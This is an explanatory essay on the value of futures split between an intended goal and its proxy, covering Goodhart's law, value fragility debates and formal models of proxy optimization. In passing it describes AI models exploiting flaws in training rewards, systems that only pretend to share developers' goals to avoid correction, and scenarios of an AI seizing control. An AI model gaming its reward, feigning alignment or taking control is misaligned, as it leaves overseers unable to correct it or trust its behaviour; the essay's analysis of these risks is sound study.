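# How valuable is a future split between an intended goal and its proxy?

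## What is a future split between a goal and its proxy, and how is its value measured?

A split future is one in which an advanced AI, or some other powerful optimizer, uses part of the universe's resources for what people wanted and the rest for something that only resembled it. Suppose a company trains a very capable AI to bring about societies in which people flourish, and the AI then settles every galaxy within reach. It builds such societies in half of the galaxies, and in the rest it builds things that merely scored well in training, such as vast numbers of simple programs that report being happy when asked but feel nothing. How much is that future worth compared with the best one that could have come about?

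Writers on the long-term future tend to sort outcomes into those that keep some value and those that keep none. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organization Forethought, breaks the expected value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, and "Flourishing" is the percentage of the possible value that the future achieves if it does avoid that. A split future is hard to place in this scheme because it could be a near-total loss or half a success, depending on what each half contains and on the moral view used to judge it.

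### Goal, proxy and share

An optimizer is anything that searches through actions or arrangements for the ones that score highest by some standard. The intended goal is what the people who set it up or trained it wanted. A proxy is a different goal that correlated with the intended one in familiar cases. The share, written s, is the fraction of all usable resources that the optimizer spends on the intended goal, so s = 0.5 in the example above.

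Developers use proxies because they cannot give a machine the intended goal directly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how current AI models exploit flaws in their training signals, developers cannot observe the true objective, so they train on a reward assembled from human ratings, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks. Early in training, higher rewards go with better answers. Later, strong optimization pushes the model toward kinds of output that the evaluator has rarely seen, where the score depends mostly on surface features that used to accompany quality.

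This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimizes the measure. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes a basketball team that drafts its players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player.

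*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small calculation to show how a proxy can look sound and still fail. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, on which the common answers score 0.2 and 0.3 and the rare one scores 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62 and 0.48 for the common answers and 0.64 for the rare one. When the model answers in its original proportions, higher rewards tend to go with higher acceptability, and acceptability averages about 0.74. A model that always picks the highest reward gives the rare answer every time, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

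### Value as a gamble

Calling one future "half as good" as another requires a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets two points on it. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and leaves no morally valuable successor, has a value of 0. A best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed estimate of how well things could go, has a value of 1.

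The value of every other future F is the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse call anything above 0.5 "mostly-great". Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A future is worth −1 if an even chance of it or the best feasible future is as good as extinction.

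The method works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory. Some reasonable views don't meet these conditions. A person may hold that certain futures can't be compared, or that "impartial goodness" is not a real property of outcomes, and on such a view a split future has no numerical value. Non-consequentialists, who deny that the right act is always the one with the best results, can still use the scale. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes hoping for a gamble from choosing it, since someone may judge that a gamble on everyone's survival is the more valuable prospect and still think it very wrong to take that risk on other people's behalf.

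A wonderful world can score low on this scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people in and around our solar system, all happy and free to live almost as they like, with no war and a restored natural world. In an illustrative table, Forethought gives this society a value of 0.8 on two moral views that cap how good a future can be, and 0.0001 on a view with no cap. Even 0.0001 looks too high, because the same essay counts 20 billion galaxies that a civilization from Earth could affect. On a view with no cap, an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would reach about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, and common-sense utopia occupies only the area around a single star. Its score is low because so much more was possible, not because the lives in it are worse, and our own world with all its misery removed might rank just as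 close to zero.

### Adding up the two shares

The gap between 0.8 and 0.0001 comes from how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. Classical utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, is the usual example. Forethought points out that, on linear views, if the universe is divided into large parcels, each parcel contributes to the total value independently of the others. The value of a split future is then a weighted sum.

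**W = s·q + (1 − s)·r**

W is the value of the whole future. The value-efficiency of the intended share, q, is the value it produces per unit of resources relative to the best possible use, and r is the same quantity for the proxy's share. If r is 0, the proxy's galaxies have the same value as empty ones, and if r is negative, they contain something bad.

The formula is a bookkeeping device, not a result from the literature. It assumes that the optimizer acquires as many resources as a best feasible future would have; if the optimizer acquired only 90% of them, W would shrink by a tenth. A comment on *Good v. Optimal Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly models the value of the future as a product of the resources that humanity can reach, its beliefs about how best to use them, and its ability to act on those beliefs. W instead measures the quality of use separately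 for each share and adds the results.

| Share s | Efficiency of intended share, q | Efficiency of proxy's share, r | Value W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −0.02 | about −0.01 |

The top row shows the opening example, assuming that the flourishing societies are as good as societies can be and the programs feel nothing. This future is exactly as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction, so it falls just short of mostly-great.

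In the row below it, the AI still devotes half the galaxies to what people intended, but what they intended was far from the best use of a galaxy. The figure of 0.03 comes from a toy model in which Forethought treats the value of a future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. That product averages 1/32, or about 0.03. If anything like that model is right, the quality of the intended share matters much more than its size, because losing half the universe divides the value by 2, while average scores on the five factors divide it by 32.

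In the last two rows, the proxy's share of resources does harm. If half the resources are used well, harm one-fifth as intense as the good from the best use removes a tenth of the possible value. If only 1% are used well, harm one-fiftieth as intense makes the whole future worse than extinction. In general, W is negative when r is below −s·q/(1 − s). At q = 1, that threshold is −1 for an even split and about −0.01 for a share of 1%, so a small share can offset only very mild harm.

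MacAskill and Moorhouse write in a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* that the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to them to have essentially no value. This impression concerns possible uses in general, and a proxy is a special case because it once correlated with something people wanted. That could make it better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter, or worse if, for instance, it involves minds that can suffer. Work on Goodhart's law does not settle whether r is positive or negative either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimizing hard for a proxy may stay useful, become useless or actively harm the true goal, depending on how extreme the errors in the proxy can get. "Harm" there means that further optimization makes the outcome worse by the standard of the true goal, which can happen while the outcome's value is still well above zero.

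Some people hold a satiable view instead of a linear one. On this view, a modest amount of resources already gives most of the possible value, and more resources add little. The sum above then fails, because the value one parcel adds depends on how much the others already provide. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. A share of one billionth (s = 0.000000001) is about twenty galaxies, far more room than that society needs, so a split future with that share could be worth 0.8 or more if the rest did no harm. Raising the share to the whole universe would add 0.2 at most.

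Another comment on *Good v. Optimal Futures* cites a compromise from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman that uses this difference. It would fill 99.99% of the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and leave the rest to humans and their descendants. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure would get nearly everything, and people with satiable views would still have enormous territory.

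### Half the universe

The formula assumes two separate parcels, each used well for its own purpose. An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much this assumption matters. One participant argued that an AI with partly utilitarian values would be, by utilitarian standards, only a few times less valuable than a fully utilitarian one. A critic expected it to be worse by orders of magnitude, because at high levels of capability the pursuit of almost anything else diverges from the pursuit of utility. This is a version of value fragility, the claim that a future intensely optimized for slightly different values is worth little by one's own. The defender of partly utilitarian AI replied with an example in which an agent with a mixed objective optimizes about half of the accessible universe for utilitarian value, about half for some other value that also grows with scale, and a few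 planets for ordinary human values that do not. By utilitarian standards, the result would be about half as good as a universe optimized entirely for utility.

The critic agreed that such a universe would presumably contain about half the utility, and that whatever the AI spent on other ends would produce roughly none, which amounts to setting r at 0. But the critic doubted that a mixed goal would ever lead to such a universe. The critic thought a superintelligence would have little moral uncertainty left, and would not respond to what remained by giving each value its own budget. The critic also thought a lasting compromise between powerful agents with different values was less likely than a single agent in control, or several agents that had converged on one goal. The defender thought compromise was more likely, because a team builds any advanced AI and its members would press for their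 own values.

A different commenter sided with the critic at first because of a calculation. If a partly utilitarian AI meant ten billion happy humans around the average star, then an AI that used every joule to produce good experiences would create at least 10¹⁵ times as much utility. In the formula's terms, though, that scenario has no utilitarian parcel, because every star serves one blended purpose, and the value-efficiency of the whole is at most about 10⁻¹⁵. The defender replied that such an AI was hardly utilitarian in any sense, and described instead an agent that decides by a kind of parliament of moral views in which utilitarians hold more than a tenth of the seats. The commenter accepted the correction and proposed asking how much representation utilitarianism could expect in an AI's values.

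A view's representation can differ from its share of the galaxies, as the defender went on to note. If the other members of the parliament had satiable views, 5% of the seats might get utilitarians more than half of what they want. Conversely, in the language-model example, acceptability had 60% of the weight in the reward, but the optimizer produced only the least acceptable answer.

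## Why might a slightly wrong goal leave almost nothing of value?

Many writers on AI risk expect r, the value-efficiency of the proxy's share, to be close to 0 even when the proxy closely resembles what people wanted. The usual source for this view is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky claimed that the future will be nearly worthless unless the goals that steer it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals.

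### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument assumes that valuable things exist because someone who values them acts to bring them about. The standard example of an agent with the wrong goal is a paperclip maximizer, an AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Nothing in that procedure produces friendship or music as a side effect, and a flourishing alien civilization won't appear by itself either.

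Yudkowsky uses boredom to argue that an intelligent mind won't necessarily end up with the important human values just because those values are useful. An agent that never tried anything new would do badly, so almost any capable agent explores. But an efficient agent explores only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, then repeats the best option it has found. Humans, by contrast, keep wanting novelty for its own sake. Natural selection gave them that desire because it helped their ancestors reproduce, and they now feel it whether or not it still does.

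In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky roughly estimated how likely other minds are to share such traits. He thought an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, gave human-style boredom a medium probability, and thought a sense of humor unlikely. For an AI that arose from self-improving code or careless programming, he lowered the probability of pleasure and pain to medium and of boredom to low.

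A mind without boredom would not notice anything missing, because it would judge its goals by those same goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), quotes a later statement of this point by Yudkowsky. A mind with a false belief makes predictions that fail, so experience pushes it toward the truth. No similar pressure corrects a goal that matches human wishes in every training case but differs from them elsewhere.

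Human values have many components, and Yudkowsky holds that losing just one can ruin everything. An AI with nearly all of them except boredom might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. An AI that cared how people felt, but not whether their feelings matched anything real, might create minds that feel they have made a great discovery or found the perfect lover when they have done neither. An AI that didn't value conscious experience might fill the universe with machines that make real discoveries and enjoy none of them, though Yudkowsky was not certain that such machines are possible. He allowed that the future could survive some omissions. But a fatal one would be permanent, because once the agents in control lack a value, nobody is left who wants to restore it.

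A cosmopolitan reader may object that beings quite unlike us could value their own goals, and that a universe of such beings would be fine. Yudkowsky agrees that a good future might be full of creatures whose lives we could not understand, but he replies that wanting such variety is itself a human preference. A paperclip maximizer does not aim for a rich and surprising universe, so if the people who want such a universe lose control, no one will create it.

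It is less clear how exact the inheritance has to be. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if someone began mutating an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly. But elsewhere Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would be worst, and added that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that independently evolved just these. That is a much larger target than one exact specification, since such aliens could differ from us in humor, taste and much else.

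### From "not optimized" to "almost worthless"

If Yudkowsky is right about all of this, a future controlled by the wrong optimizer won't be optimized for human values. Calling that future almost worthless is a stronger claim, because things can please us even if nobody designed them to, as the Alps please hikers.

To close the gap, one reviewer of the debate added the premise that making the universe even decently good by human standards takes resources that could serve many other purposes, and that most of those purposes go better if none of the resources are spent on humans. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would leave no gardens standing, because each one takes up resources it could use to make paperclips.

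This argument is convincing for goals picked at random that always benefit from more resources. But a proxy is not a random goal, and it may compete with the intended goal less than paperclips compete with gardens. If an AI fills galaxies with programs that only report being happy, it has produced nothing a hedonist values, but a small change to its goal, requiring the programs to be happy, would make the same galaxies enormously valuable to that hedonist. Some goals also require few resources. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be content in a universe that someone else had filled with paperclips, and if it had to make one itself, it would then have no use for the remaining galaxies.

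The premise does not apply to resources that the optimizer spends on the intended goal. Yudkowsky's conclusion that almost nothing of value remains therefore applies to a universe where s is 0. If s is larger, the argument covers only the proxy's part, and if it is correct about that part, W comes to s·q.

The argument also depends on a particular kind of moral view. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering would see little wrong with a universe of paperclips or rocks.

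### Slight differences and extreme optimization

Human values and paperclip-making differ enormously, so comparing them is a poor test of what a slight difference does. Carlsmith has tried to separate the different claims that people call fragility. His definitions use an agent's values on reflection, meaning the values it would endorse after thinking them through under good conditions.

Value fragility is the claim that if two agents' values on reflection differ even slightly, a future optimized intensely for one agent's values will be worth little by the other's. Whether people's values would converge on reflection is a separate question. Two people with slightly different desires and convictions today might reach identical values, and then fragility would not harm them. Or their values might still differ somewhat but not be fragile, so that each admires the other's ideal world. Someone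 should expect to find almost any other person's ideal future nearly worthless only if people's values fail to converge and value is also fragile.

Carlsmith presses this consequence because the usual argument doesn't limit which differences in values matter. Some of his friends would accept a universe that repeats one optimal experience, or one in which people live inside machines that simulate a good life. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends are in effect paperclip maximizers. Classical utilitarians might split into camps with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, and each camp would see the others' universes as waste. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would lead a person to trust only their present self with the future, since even reading a book might change their values a little. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he thinks a great many humans would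 create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would. But he calls robust convergence among people a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

The closest thing he has found to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law. Two measures of value can be correlated across a limited range of familiar options but may not be across the far larger space that a powerful optimizer searches. If the correlation disappears entirely there, B learns nothing about how good a world is by B's measure from the fact that it is the best possible by A's, and should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Anyone who values a random arrangement at roughly 0 should then set r to roughly 0.

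The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger can take any line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but farther out the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but taking utilitarianism to its extreme might mean filling the universe with drugged rats, while taking religion to its extreme might mean filling it with hymns.

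Alexander's comparison shows that theories can diverge after a long stretch of agreement, but not that every pair of similar goals does so, or that nothing of value remains when they do. Carlsmith notes that the argument needs much more detail about when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument also depends on how hard the optimizer searches. Suppose developers wanted an AI to be helpful, harmless and honest, and it acquired slightly odd versions of those concepts. In everyday work it might behave much as they hoped. The oddities would become disastrous only if the AI pushed its concepts into situations far from anything in its training, and an AI with some non-consequentialist values, or one built to optimize mildly, might never do that.

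### Clips, staples and tacks

According to a multi-agent version of value fragility, dividing control of the future among several agents with different goals does not help, although many people find this prospect less worrying than one agent in charge. Suppose several agents divide the universe, and none of them has quite the same values as agent A. One fills its galaxies with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. If A values none of these things, this universe is no better for A than one filled only with paperclips.

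In the formula, A's s is 0 and every parcel's r is 0, so the total is 0. A parcel helps A only if its owner's values are close enough to A's that intense optimization for them still produces what A values. Under strict fragility, the two sets of values must be identical, so a parcel doesn't help A even if its owner values many things, including a rough version of what A wants.

On a linear view, dividing the future among more owners doesn't raise its expected value for A, although it gives A more chances of an exact match. Suppose n agents each receive an equal share, and each has a probability p of holding exactly A's values. The expected share held by agents with A's values is n · p · (1/n), which equals p however many agents there are. If p is 1%, A has a 1% chance of everything under a single ruler and an expected 1% of the galaxies under a hundred owners. On a satiable view, the number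 of owners makes a large difference, because one matching owner may be enough. If the agents' values are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred matches is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The future may not be divided into separate estates. Agents with different values could merge their goals into a single compromise, which A should judge like any other slightly wrong goal. They might also keep correcting one another. In reply to the many-agent argument, one commenter suggested that societies of many agents reward cooperative behavior, since everyone wants everyone else to cooperate, and that a group is less likely than a single mind to overlook something important. On this view, value is only moderately fragile, and a mixture of agents has more chances to get it right. Carlsmith grants that a mixture of clip-makers and staple-makers may be better than one of them alone, but asks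 how much better. If none of the owners holds a value and no pressure among them would create it, diversity among them cannot supply it.

### A product of factors

One flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future if value is a product of factors, as in Forethought's toy model. The factors might include how many beings exist, how well society treats digital minds, and how varied lives are. With N of them, each scored between 0 and 1, the value is:

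**V = x₁ · x₂ · … · x_N**

If the scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their product averages 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future better than three-quarters of all others scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The good but unexceptional future therefore has about 7% of the value of the exceptional one. It has about 5% of the value of the best feasible future, if that is at the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64.

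The reason to multiply is that some goods seem to depend on one another for their value. A total utilitarian sees no value in a civilization whose members feel nothing, however large it is. Forethought also compares a future to the life of someone who has severe depression but whose life otherwise goes well, with loving friends, plenty of money and excellent health in other respects. Their overall wellbeing might be closer to an average person's than to that of people with the best lives.

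The model's pessimistic result depends heavily on its assumptions. The table gives the chance of a mostly-great future when one assumption is changed at a time. A future is mostly-great if it has more than half the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile.

| How the five scores combine | Average value | 75th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
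| Independent scores, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Five identical scores, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.24 | almost 1 | 13% |
| Independent scores, averaged | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 62% |

Real factors would be partly correlated. A society that reasons carefully about ethics is more likely to get both digital minds and population size right, and one that makes its unexamined opinions permanent is more likely to get both wrong. Forethought lists a bad process of reflection as a possible moral catastrophe, and an error there would affect many of the others. This correlation makes excellent futures more common, but they would still not be the norm.

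Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them changes the result more than correlating them does. If four scores are 1 and the fifth is 0, the product is 0 and the average is 0.8. Consciousness is a good candidate for multiplication, because most of the other goods seem to disappear without it. Variety is a more doubtful one, because someone who thinks a blissful experience is just as good the billionth time would deduct nothing for repetition, and many others would consider the repeated bliss less valuable but not worthless. Yudkowsky's examples work as multipliers only for people who share his judgments about them.

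The number of factors matters too, and nobody knows how to count them. A critic of the essay observed that if there were hundreds, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the possible value. But in this model, splitting "wellbeing" into "pleasure" and "friendship" and scoring each independently halves the calculated expected value of the future, even though the future itself is the same.

The same critic objected that the scores can't be negative, even though a civilization could spread suffering wildlife across the galaxies or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a society that did terrible things in two respects would be rated good. Harms need a separate term, which the formula for W provides by letting r fall below 0.

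Splitting the universe also limits the damage a flaw can do, because the factors multiply within each parcel, but the parcels' values add. Forethought gives the example of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without autonomy or growth. If a civilization fills every galaxy with them and wellbeing requires knowledge and friendship, it loses almost all the value it could have had. If it fills half the galaxies with happiness machines and half with people leading rich, varied lives, the second half keeps its full value whatever the machines are worth.

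### A few uses far better than the rest

Forethought gives a further reason to expect near misses to be worth far less than the best future on linear views. On such a view, some arrangement of matter yields more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss. If the value-efficiency of possible uses of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, with a few uses far more efficient than the rest, nearly every use falls well short of the best one.

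The shape of the tail makes a large difference. If the fraction of uses with an efficiency above v is proportional to 1/v, a use at the 99th percentile is a hundredth as good as one at the 99.99th. If the fraction is proportional to 1/v² instead, the use at the 99th percentile is a tenth as good.

Forethought's evidence for fat tails comes mostly from analogy. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers, and the benefits per dollar of health programs in poor countries all have fat-tailed distributions. Experiences may follow the same pattern. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described seconds of bliss during his epilepsy for which one might give ten years. Forethought treats both remarks as probably hyperbole. It also cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their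 most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

A ratio of two would not by itself support strong fragility, since the second-best option would still have half the value of the best. The respondents were also comparing how intense their memories were, while the argument depends on comparing value per unit of resources among beings that don't exist yet. Forethought adds that anyone unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should use an expected distribution that does have one, because the fat-tailed possibility accounts for nearly all the probability at the far extremes. That is correct, but someone who gives fat tails a 10% chance still gives a 90% chance to a world where many good uses may come close to the best.

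Fat tails would lower q as well as r. People who receive half the universe and use it for pleasant, ordinary societies might lose nearly as much value as if they had left it to a proxy. An exact match on 1% of the galaxies would be worth as much as a whole universe used at a hundredth of the best efficiency. It is also uncertain how the distribution applies to a proxy, because Forethought describes the uses that would be likely if people tried no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes, whereas a powerful optimizer with a nearly correct goal would search among the extremes. It could do far better than a typical civilization if its idea of the best use overlaps with ours, or worse if the two diverge at the extremes, as in Alexander's comparison.

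### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questioned the argument in 2019. She pointed out that the usual examples involve someone who lists human values and forgets an entire item, such as consciousness. Modern AI systems learn from data instead. A person describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system's impression of a face, while imperfect, usually looks very much like a face. Grace expected learned values to be imperfect in this milder way.

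She also doubted that an AI would seize control suddenly and fix its values forever. If its influence grew gradually, people could keep correcting it, and much would depend on whether they did so faster than its influence spread. By the time correction became impossible, the AI's values might be close enough to human values that people would recognize its future as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing of worth would remain, but it doesn't settle how the utopia would compare with a best feasible future. On a satiable view, it might have most of the possible value, while on a linear view it could still score close to 0, as common-sense utopia does.

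Several people who answered Grace argued that recognizing a face is too easy a test. One proposed finding the image that a trained system scores as most catlike and asking whether people would see a cat in it. When researchers search without restrictions for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns that look nothing like a photograph, even though the network classifies ordinary photographs well. This supports the extremal version of Goodhart's law, though it concerns one method applied to one kind of network. It also suggests a distinction between producing a typical good example and searching for the highest score. Grace's comparison with faces is much safer to apply to an AI that produces typical good examples.

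Another reply concerned AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Training keeps a system's values near the intended ones by penalizing behavior that departs from them. A system that behaves well for strategic reasons avoids this penalty, so its actual goal could be anything. Grace's argument is about errors in learning, so it doesn't apply to this case.

The reviewer who supplied the premise about resources thought the two sides were often answering different questions. The reviewer defined fragility as how much the value of the outcome changes when someone alters a particular thing by a particular amount, given how the rest of the world works. By this definition, human values could be fragile to changes in the goal of an all-powerful maximizer but robust to changes in the training data of a system that people can still correct. Someone who expects a sudden takeover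 and someone who expects gradual change may therefore disagree about whether value is fragile while agreeing about human values.

One participant in the exchange preferred to leave the surrounding world out of the definition and ask which measure of distance makes values fragile. Two goals that seem nearly identical to a person may be far apart in an AI's internal representations, and vice versa. The participant sketched the idea with a standard approximation from calculus, in which moving a small distance d from the best possible world reduces value by about ½·λ·d², where λ measures how sharply value curves downward in the direction of the move. If d is 0.1, the loss is 0.01 when λ is 2, but it is 1, the entire value of a best feasible future, when λ is 200. The damage from a "slightly wrong" goal therefore depends on the direction of the error and how far the optimizer can move the world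 that way.

Recent theorems show why the measure matters. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that in a continuous model of the world, some proxies that disagree with human values only very rarely still lead to the worst possible outcome under unlimited optimization. They do not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, notes that a stricter test can exclude the worst proxies. If the proxy's score is never off by more than 0.05 for any state of the world, then the state it ranks highest is at most 0.1 worse than the best. But developers would have to guarantee this accuracy for every state, including those no one has observed, and a single localized error above 0.05 would break the guarantee.

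## When does optimizing a proxy destroy what it stood for?

Optimizing a proxy close to the intended goal can ruin a future only under certain conditions. These conditions are imprecise in the philosophical argument for fragility, but several researchers have specified them in mathematical models. In each model, one optimizer controls everything its proxy could use, so none of them directly describes a split future. The models still show where the losses come from, and therefore what a reserved share would have to protect.

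### A proxy with something missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who depends on a robot to change the world. The person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. The robot's proxy rises with J of these attributes and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one eventually means having less of another. Each attribute k has a lowest possible level, bₖ.

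Their first theorem describes where the robot ends up if it settles on some final state s\*:

**s\*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits**

The robot will not finish optimizing until every omitted attribute is at its minimum. As long as one is above its minimum, the robot can get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

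The minimum might be tolerable, in which case the person loses little. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. For any utility level u, however low, consider the set of possible states that are at least that good. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then for every u, any such proxy and any attribute k it omits, there is a level B such that the robot drives utility down to u or below whenever bₖ is less than B. The converse also holds.

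An example with two attributes shows both theorems at work. Let x be the goods an economy produces and y the health of its environment, with x + y at most 10, and let utility be

**U = (1 − 2⁻ˣ) + (1 − 2⁻ʸ)**

The first unit of either attribute adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25. Losses accelerate below zero, so an environment at −1 contributes −1 and one at −3 contributes −7. The robot's proxy is x alone, and the economy starts with some resources unused.

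| Goods x (the proxy) | Environment y | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13 | −3 | −6 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

The proxy improves in every row. At first the robot uses idle resources, and the person benefits until the economy reaches the best possible state, with 5 units each of goods and environmental health. After that, every additional unit of goods reduces environmental health by one unit. The final result depends on how far environmental health can fall. If its minimum is 0, the person keeps about half of the best possible utility. If it is −10, they would be far better off with 0 units of both.

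This result depends on diminishing returns. If utility were x + y, the last row would score 10, the same as the second, and the robot could trade environment for goods forever without doing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this using an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility that a small increase adds, divided by how much of the constraint it uses up. Compactness is guaranteed, for example, if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, every attribute uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint per unit, and each attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero without ever rising as the attribute grows.

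The same paper includes an example that is less bleak than its theorems. A platform ranks posts, and its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the platform optimizes, utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. But the best possible ranking gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20, while maximizing revenue plus engagement gives those two about 7.1 each and the others 0, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the best result. The platform has no reason to push diversity below zero, because under this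 constraint that would use up resources instead of freeing them.

In a split future, how low the omitted goal can fall matters as much as its omission. An optimizer whose proxy leaves out the intended goal will reduce s, the share of galaxies devoted to that goal, to 0, but s can't fall below 0. On a linear view, the future therefore becomes much worse than extinction only if the proxy's own use of the galaxies does harm.

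### Holding, updating and stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and then combine them. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy then raises utility, provided the proxy weights its own attributes correctly. In the example, the environment stays at 5 and the robot stops at 5 units of goods. But the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down.

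The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between checks the robot might destroy a vast amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. If the robot behaves in the worst possible way, the person's best policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones in the proxy. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, an efficient robot improves the world as long as it doesn't change the world too much before the next update.

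At the start of the example, a unit of goods is worth about 16 times as much as a unit of environmental health, so it makes sense to tell the robot to maximize goods. Once both attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. With more attributes, the person can combine the remedies by repeatedly having the robot trade off the most and least sensitive attributes while holding the rest fixed. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about U and C, this process converges to the best possible state.

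### How much a proxy has to contain

People might hope to avoid all this supervision by giving the AI a good enough goal at the outset. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a minimum amount of information about people's real preferences that such a goal must carry. In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward function, r\*, which scores complete outcomes between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy, r̂. It knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

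Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between two baselines. The higher baseline, the "contemporary value", is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The lower, the "primordial value", is the reward the designer can expect when a fully capable agent pursues the best goal chosen without that information. For example, a humanoid robot with randomly set controls falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but safe, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. They therefore expect the primordial value to be near 0 and the contemporary value to be well above it.

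To stay above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

**I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ v)**

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under an uninformed goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here for two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

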